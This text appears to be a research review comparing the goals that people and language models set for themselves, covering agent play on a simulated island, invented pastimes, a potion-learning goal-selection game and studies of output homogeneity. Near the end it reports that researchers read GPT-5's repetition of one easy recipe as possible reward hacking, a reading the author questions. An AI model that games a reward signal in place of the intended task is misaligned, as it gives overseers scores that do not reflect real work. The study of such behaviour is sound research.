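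This episode appears to meet every condition, including the one for open-ended curiosity. But the researchers picked it as an illustration, so it can't show that agents usually choose their actions this way. To test that properly, researchers would need to offer an agent several equally useful actions and see whether it preferred the most informative one. Amayuelas and colleagues recommend saying that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated in systems like this, rather than that it is absent.

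Play doesn't require curiosity. Agent 12's 25 drawings probably taught it little about the island, yet they are among the clearest examples of a goal pursued for its own sake. Eko is therefore autotelic whether or not it is curious. But it has no numerical reward, so its judgements of its own success affect its later behaviour only through what it writes down.

### The five test goals in RATs and Eko

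RATs could set itself only a small part of the five test goals. It could propose putting a ball in a bin, if the scene had both, but its single-step tasks can't include keeping score, building the tallest tower, or a project that takes six years. When a task has predicates, the simulator checks them. Otherwise, RATs may rely on a model that judges images.

Eko's agents set themselves goals close to four of the five. Agent 9's basketball, throwing cubes at the ring, resembles the bin game, and an agent could easily write a program to keep score. Four of the thirteen agents built towers of at least ten cubes. An agent can count the levels from the cubes' positions and save its record, so it always has a height to beat and needs no fixed target. The circuit without touching the ground is like the throw from the rug, because the rule has to hold the whole time, but an agent that checks its position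 only now and then could miss a brief touch. Agent 12's drawings are the closest match to Gareth Wild's project. The agent worked from a list of figures in hourly sessions, much as Wild used a spreadsheet on his shopping trips. An agent could keep a list of 211 spaces just as easily, although one missing or false entry could make it repeat a space or skip one. The island has nothing like a school, but an agent could write down a goal as vague as doing well at school and decide later what it meant.

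In all of these cases, the agent would judge its own success, using the positions it reads and programs it writes. This lets it pursue goals that nobody has written a test for, but also lets an error like the one in Agent 10's juggling program last until the agent notices it.

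## How people and language models differ in the goals they set

An LLM can state almost any goal, and Eko's agents show that it can also act on goals it sets itself. But its goals will still be narrow if it keeps picking the same few. Two experiments gave people and LLMs the same open choice and compared what they did. In one they invented pastimes, and in the other they chose from a short list of things to learn.

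### Inventing ways to pass the time

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 adults to imagine being in a room with a given list of household objects and using them to pass the time. Each participant invented at least three tasks and gave each one a title, a setup, a goal and a scoring system. The format resembles the bedroom games, except that nobody played the tasks they invented.

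Some participants saw a list of 32 objects, while others saw only 25 because the researchers had removed seven entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. Each list also included either a person or a mannequin, to test whether company would prompt social goals.

GPT-4o did the same exercise in two versions. One used only the instructions. The other added a participant's questionnaire results on personal values and thinking style, so every person had a matching run of the model. Software then sorted all 1,718 tasks into themes.

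| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| More than one player (lists with a person) | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When the model was given a profile, 74% of the tasks it wrote were mental or artistic, while people produced a more even mix. When the list included a person, 83% of participants came up with at least one social task, such as a guessing game or a pillow fight. The profile did little to reduce these differences between the model and people, and the model proposed slightly fewer social tasks with a profile than without one.

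Another 75 people rated the tasks without knowing which came from the model. They found the profiled model's tasks more novel and more fun, and said they demanded more thought but less physical effort, with less use of the arms and lower body.

Raters found the model's tasks only slightly more fun than people's. If the researchers compared each task's average rating, their test statistics imply that a random task from the model beat a random human one for fun about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is about 64% for novelty and 79% for mental demand. The comparison may have favoured the model, because raters saw every task that people wrote but only the first one that the model wrote for each profile, and people's third or fourth ideas may have been duller than their first.

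Writing style could also have helped the model. Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4 reword every game before anyone rated it, but Lu and colleagues don't describe doing this. Average ratings also can't show how much people disagree about fun. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), which covered 121 games, people sometimes split into two camps over a single game.

### Values, bodies and the missing chores

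Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to two things they think the model lacks. The first is a set of values that drives its choices. The more participants valued openness to change over tradition and security, the more novel and fun raters found their tasks. The effect of thinking style depended on the room. Systematic thinkers came up with more enjoyable tasks from the short list, and intuitive thinkers did so from the long one.

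The second possible explanation is that people have bodies. They know from experience what they can do with a pillow or a coat hanger, whereas GPT-4o learned about these objects mostly from text. This is consistent with the lack of physical tasks among GPT-4o's goals, but the experiment didn't vary anything about bodies, so it can't confirm the explanation.

The evidence about values is also incomplete. Even when the model was given profiles, its tasks stayed far from people's on average. But the results don't include the more direct test of whether profiles high in openness led the model to write more novel tasks, as openness did in people. The average difference can't answer this, because a model could respond to every profile in the right direction and still write too much about music.

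Lu and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation. Developers train chatbots on human feedback, which rewards answers that people find helpful or engaging. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pass the time probably doesn't want to be told to tidy a shelf, even if they would have done that anyway. GPT-4o may have been trying to give good suggestions instead of imitating what a person would do with a free hour.

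If so, better information might close some of the gap. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) gave agents real data on how different groups of people spend their day. These agents reproduced the timing of daily routines much better than agents without the data. This is useful for simulation, but the household chores come from the data, not from any preference of the model's.

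Other experiments suggest that LLMs have some preferences among tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models had to choose between two tasks and do the one they chose. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

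Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job and then do the version they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. The results don't mean that a model feels bored, and Wang and colleagues didn't test people for comparison. But they suggest that GPT-4o does have preferences, and that its pastimes differed from people's because those preferences are different.

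### Choosing which potion to learn

Inventing a goal and choosing one are separate abilities, and choosing is much easier to measure when the goals come from a fixed list. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which the player is an alchemist who can try to brew six potions. Each potion has one secret recipe of either two or four ingredients in a particular order. The player picks from four ingredients and can't repeat any, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one. After each attempt, a flask either fills up or stays empty.

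The game has three stages:

1. The player tries each potion twice, in an order that the game sets.
2. For 144 rounds, the player chooses which potion to attempt.
3. In a surprise test, the player has to make each potion four times without feedback, along with two new potions whose recipes follow from the others.

Players earn nothing for success, and nobody tells them to learn the recipes, so the test shows what they learned unprompted. A player who found one recipe and repeated it would succeed throughout the second stage and then fail most of the third.

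The human data came from 175 university students who had played the game on screen for an earlier study. The researchers had five models play a text version 50 times each. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth was Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

To measure how widely a player spread their choices, the researchers calculated *goal entropy*:

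H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of free rounds that the player spent on potion i. The score ranges from 0, when a player chooses only one potion, to ln 6 (about 1.79), when a player chooses all six equally often. A player who picks one potion 141 times and each of three others once scores 0.12.

| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
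| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Success in free rounds | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success in the surprise test (original six) | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe early and repeated it for the rest of the game. It scored 22% on the test, close to the 17% a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen behaved similarly.

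Claude's entropy was low for a different reason. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and it mostly failed to brew that potion. Molinaro and colleagues count Claude among the models that preferred easy goals, but this may only reflect how often an easy potion came first. Four of the six potions are easy ones that need just two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick an easy one 67% of the time. People chose the hard potions slightly more often than a random player would.

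Gemini came closest to people. It repeated potions and chose easy ones at rates that didn't differ significantly from theirs. Like many of the students, it also cycled regularly through the potions, which GPT-5, Claude and Qwen never did. But its entropy was significantly lower than people's, and it learned far more consistently.

### How people decided what to learn

*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier study by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), examined the students' own choices. In the potion game, learning progress as most autotelic agents measure it stays at zero until the player's first success. But a player who remembers their failures gets closer with each one, like someone working through the combinations of a lock.

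The researchers called this *latent learning progress*. For a potion that the player hasn't yet solved, they defined it as

L = 1 − (different recipes tried) / (possible recipes)

After nine different failures with a two-ingredient potion, L is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. It falls to 0 once the player finds the recipe. Despite its name, L therefore measures how much of the search is left.

They then compared several formulas for predicting which potion a player would choose next. One that combined the player's recent success with L best predicted the choices of an estimated 63% of players. The version that used ordinary learning progress instead of L was best for only 12%. On average, players favoured potions that they rarely made but had nearly finished searching. Many stayed with one potion until they had solved it and then moved on to another.

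An autotelic agent could use the same signal to detect progress before its first success. This only works if the possibilities can be counted and each failure rules one out. It would work less well for a robot gripper, because missing a target by a centimetre rules out very little.

The students also differed widely from one another. The researchers sorted them into four groups. The largest, with 75 players, scored 86% on the test. The eight players in the smallest group kept making a few potions they had already learned, and succeeded in 67% of their free rounds but only 46% of the test. One student who played this way described the strategy as "I used the one that let me win each time." So people do use GPT-5's strategy, but rarely, and few of them took it as far as GPT-5 did.

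### Reasoning, personas and other wordings

GPT-5 played with its reasoning set to the minimum, which may explain why its choices were so repetitive. To check this, Molinaro and colleagues asked three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, with an entropy of 0.04 and a success rate of 99% in the free rounds. Qwen's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73, and its test score doubled to 38%. Gemini's entropy rose to 1.70, in line with people's, but it now repeated potions much less often than people did. The researchers conclude that reasoning had little impact, which is fair for GPT-5 but understates the change in Qwen.

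An earlier experiment found a larger benefit from reasoning. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared people and models in a game about combining elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, except o1, a reasoning model. The aim of that game was discovery, whereas the potion game leaves the aim open, and reasoning may only have helped GPT-5 carry out the aim it had already adopted.

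The researchers also told models to act as a university student taking part for course credit. This changed the behavior of GPT-5 and Qwen very little, but Gemini then cycled through the potions about ten times, compared with about twice for people.

Next, they changed the story, replacing the potions with acrobatic moves in one version and every important word with an invented one in another. GPT-5's entropy stayed close to zero in both. Gemini's fell to 1.02 with the acrobatics, equivalent to splitting its choices evenly among fewer than three moves, so its resemblance to people depended partly on the wording. Claude succeeded in 45% of its free rounds with the acrobatics, up from 7% with the potions, but it still practised one move almost exclusively.

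Finally, a newer model, GPT-5.4, played on a web page like the one the students had used. It had an entropy of 0.30, repeated its last choice 84% of the time and scored 18% on the test. It often repeated a recipe that had just failed. Trouble reading the screen or clicking on it may explain some of this, but the result makes it unlikely that the text format alone caused the difference from people.

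A more serious complication is that the instructions describe a game about creating potions, and GPT-5 did create one in nearly every round. Molinaro and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But the only reward was a full flask, and nobody had asked GPT-5 to learn the recipes. The students weren't asked to either, but most of them set out to learn the recipes anyway. The experiment therefore shows a real difference in what people and models do when the aim is open, but not that GPT-5 was unable to vary its goals. It might have varied them if asked to learn all six recipes, although the goal would then have come from the researchers.

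### Variety within a run and across runs

Goal entropy measures variety within one run, not across runs. Suppose six copies of a model each pick a different potion and stick to it. Each copy has an entropy of 0, although together they pick all six available potions. If all six copies instead rotate through the potions in the same order, each has the maximum entropy, but their choices are identical.

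The models in the potion game were narrow in different ways. GPT-5 and Claude both varied little within a run. Claude's favourite potion was always the first on the list, while GPT-5's wasn't always in the same place. Gemini spread its choices widely within each run, but its runs all ended with similar test scores. People varied both within and between runs. The standard deviation of test scores was 3 percentage points for Gemini and 32 for people.

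Variety within a run matters most to someone who lets an agent plan what they will study, but variety across runs matters more when millions of people ask the same model what to do with their weekend. Using several models may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which covered more than 70 models, found that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Models also show some similarity in the tasks they choose. When Wang and colleagues compared how pairs of models ranked ten kinds of question to answer, the typical correlation was about 0.79. For rankings of sectors of professional work, it was 0.5 to 0.6.

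Improving each answer doesn't necessarily make a set of answers more varied, as *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) points out. In the pastimes example, raters judged the model's tasks one at a time and found them more novel than people's, even though about three-quarters of the model's tasks belonged to one theme. A task about playing the kalimba, a small thumb piano, seems original on its own, but not once the model has suggested it to everyone.

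Combining models can bring their ratings closer to people's if the models are different enough. Mishra and colleagues compared how interesting people and LLMs found maths problems. The closest single model was 12.4 points from people, but a pool of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 was 9.1 points away, similar to the 9.5 points between two halves of the human group. The result held when the researchers chose the pool using some problems and tested it on others. A pool of GPT-5 and o3 was 20.6 points away. The ratings were of existing problems, so a mixed pool might not restore the same variety when models invent goals themselves.

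### Newer models and freer settings

Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in the two comparisons, and neither experiment appears to have a published replication with the leading models of late 2026. The small settings are also a limitation, because a menu of six potions leaves no room to invent a goal, and a request to pass the time in a room is unlikely to lead to a project like Gareth Wild's.

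The evidence from freer settings is mixed. Eko's agents, which ran on a newer Claude model, took up many different activities, so an LLM doesn't always settle on one goal. But they also had a richer world and regular encouragement, and no people played on the island for comparison.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less initiative. They gave ten mostly small or older models access to realistic public-service files, such as a hospital's ward staffing plans, with open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." The models read the records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote nothing before they ran out of turns or time. Only 19% of runs produced a document or a task that the model had set itself. With an explicit request for a summary, 86% of runs produced something.

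The potion game can't detect this kind of passivity because it forces a choice in every round. Results also depend on the model. In the public-service files, the share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, although much of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. Changing the model made more difference than changing the instructions. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) also found that agents without a task behaved in ways characteristic of their model. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are therefore poor evidence about LLMs in general.

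### When an agent should choose as people do

Molinaro and colleagues point out that matching people isn't always desirable. For example, in one of their checks, the models played a fishing game from an earlier psychology experiment. The player fills a net with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish) and loses their progress by switching to another. Switching is still sometimes the better choice because the supply of each animal keeps changing, but people tend to stick with one animal for too long.

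Gemini and Qwen stuck with a goal about as long as people did, and GPT-5 stuck with one longer. Claude switched goals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10. Centaur gave up too early, despite being trained on human behaviour. Gemini may have matched people partly from memory, since the human data were public and could have been in its training data. A model should copy people's stubbornness when it simulates a participant in a study of stubbornness, but not when its task is to fill nets.

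To simulate people, a model has to reproduce both the average person and the differences between people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats too little variety as a more serious problem when the average is also wrong. GPT-4o's pastimes look like this more serious case, because the model favoured one theme and people favoured another.

An adviser's suggestions need to suit the person choosing a goal, rather than the average of 176 people. The runs with profiles are the most relevant evidence, and they are discouraging because GPT-4o mostly suggested mental and artistic activities even when it had details of a person's values.

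If an autotelic agent is meant to acquire skills, what it learns matters more than how closely it resembles people. Gemini learned more recipes than the typical student, so differing from people on the test isn't a defect. GPT-5 learned about one recipe, which would be a poor result for any learner. The value of variety also depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that users want variety in brainstorming and creative writing, but that personalization can call for more uniform answers.

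Anyone who aims to match people still has to choose which people to match. The alchemists all came from one university's volunteer pool, and their average age was 21. They were used to studying for tests, which may be one reason so many of them rehearsed recipes nobody had asked them to learn.
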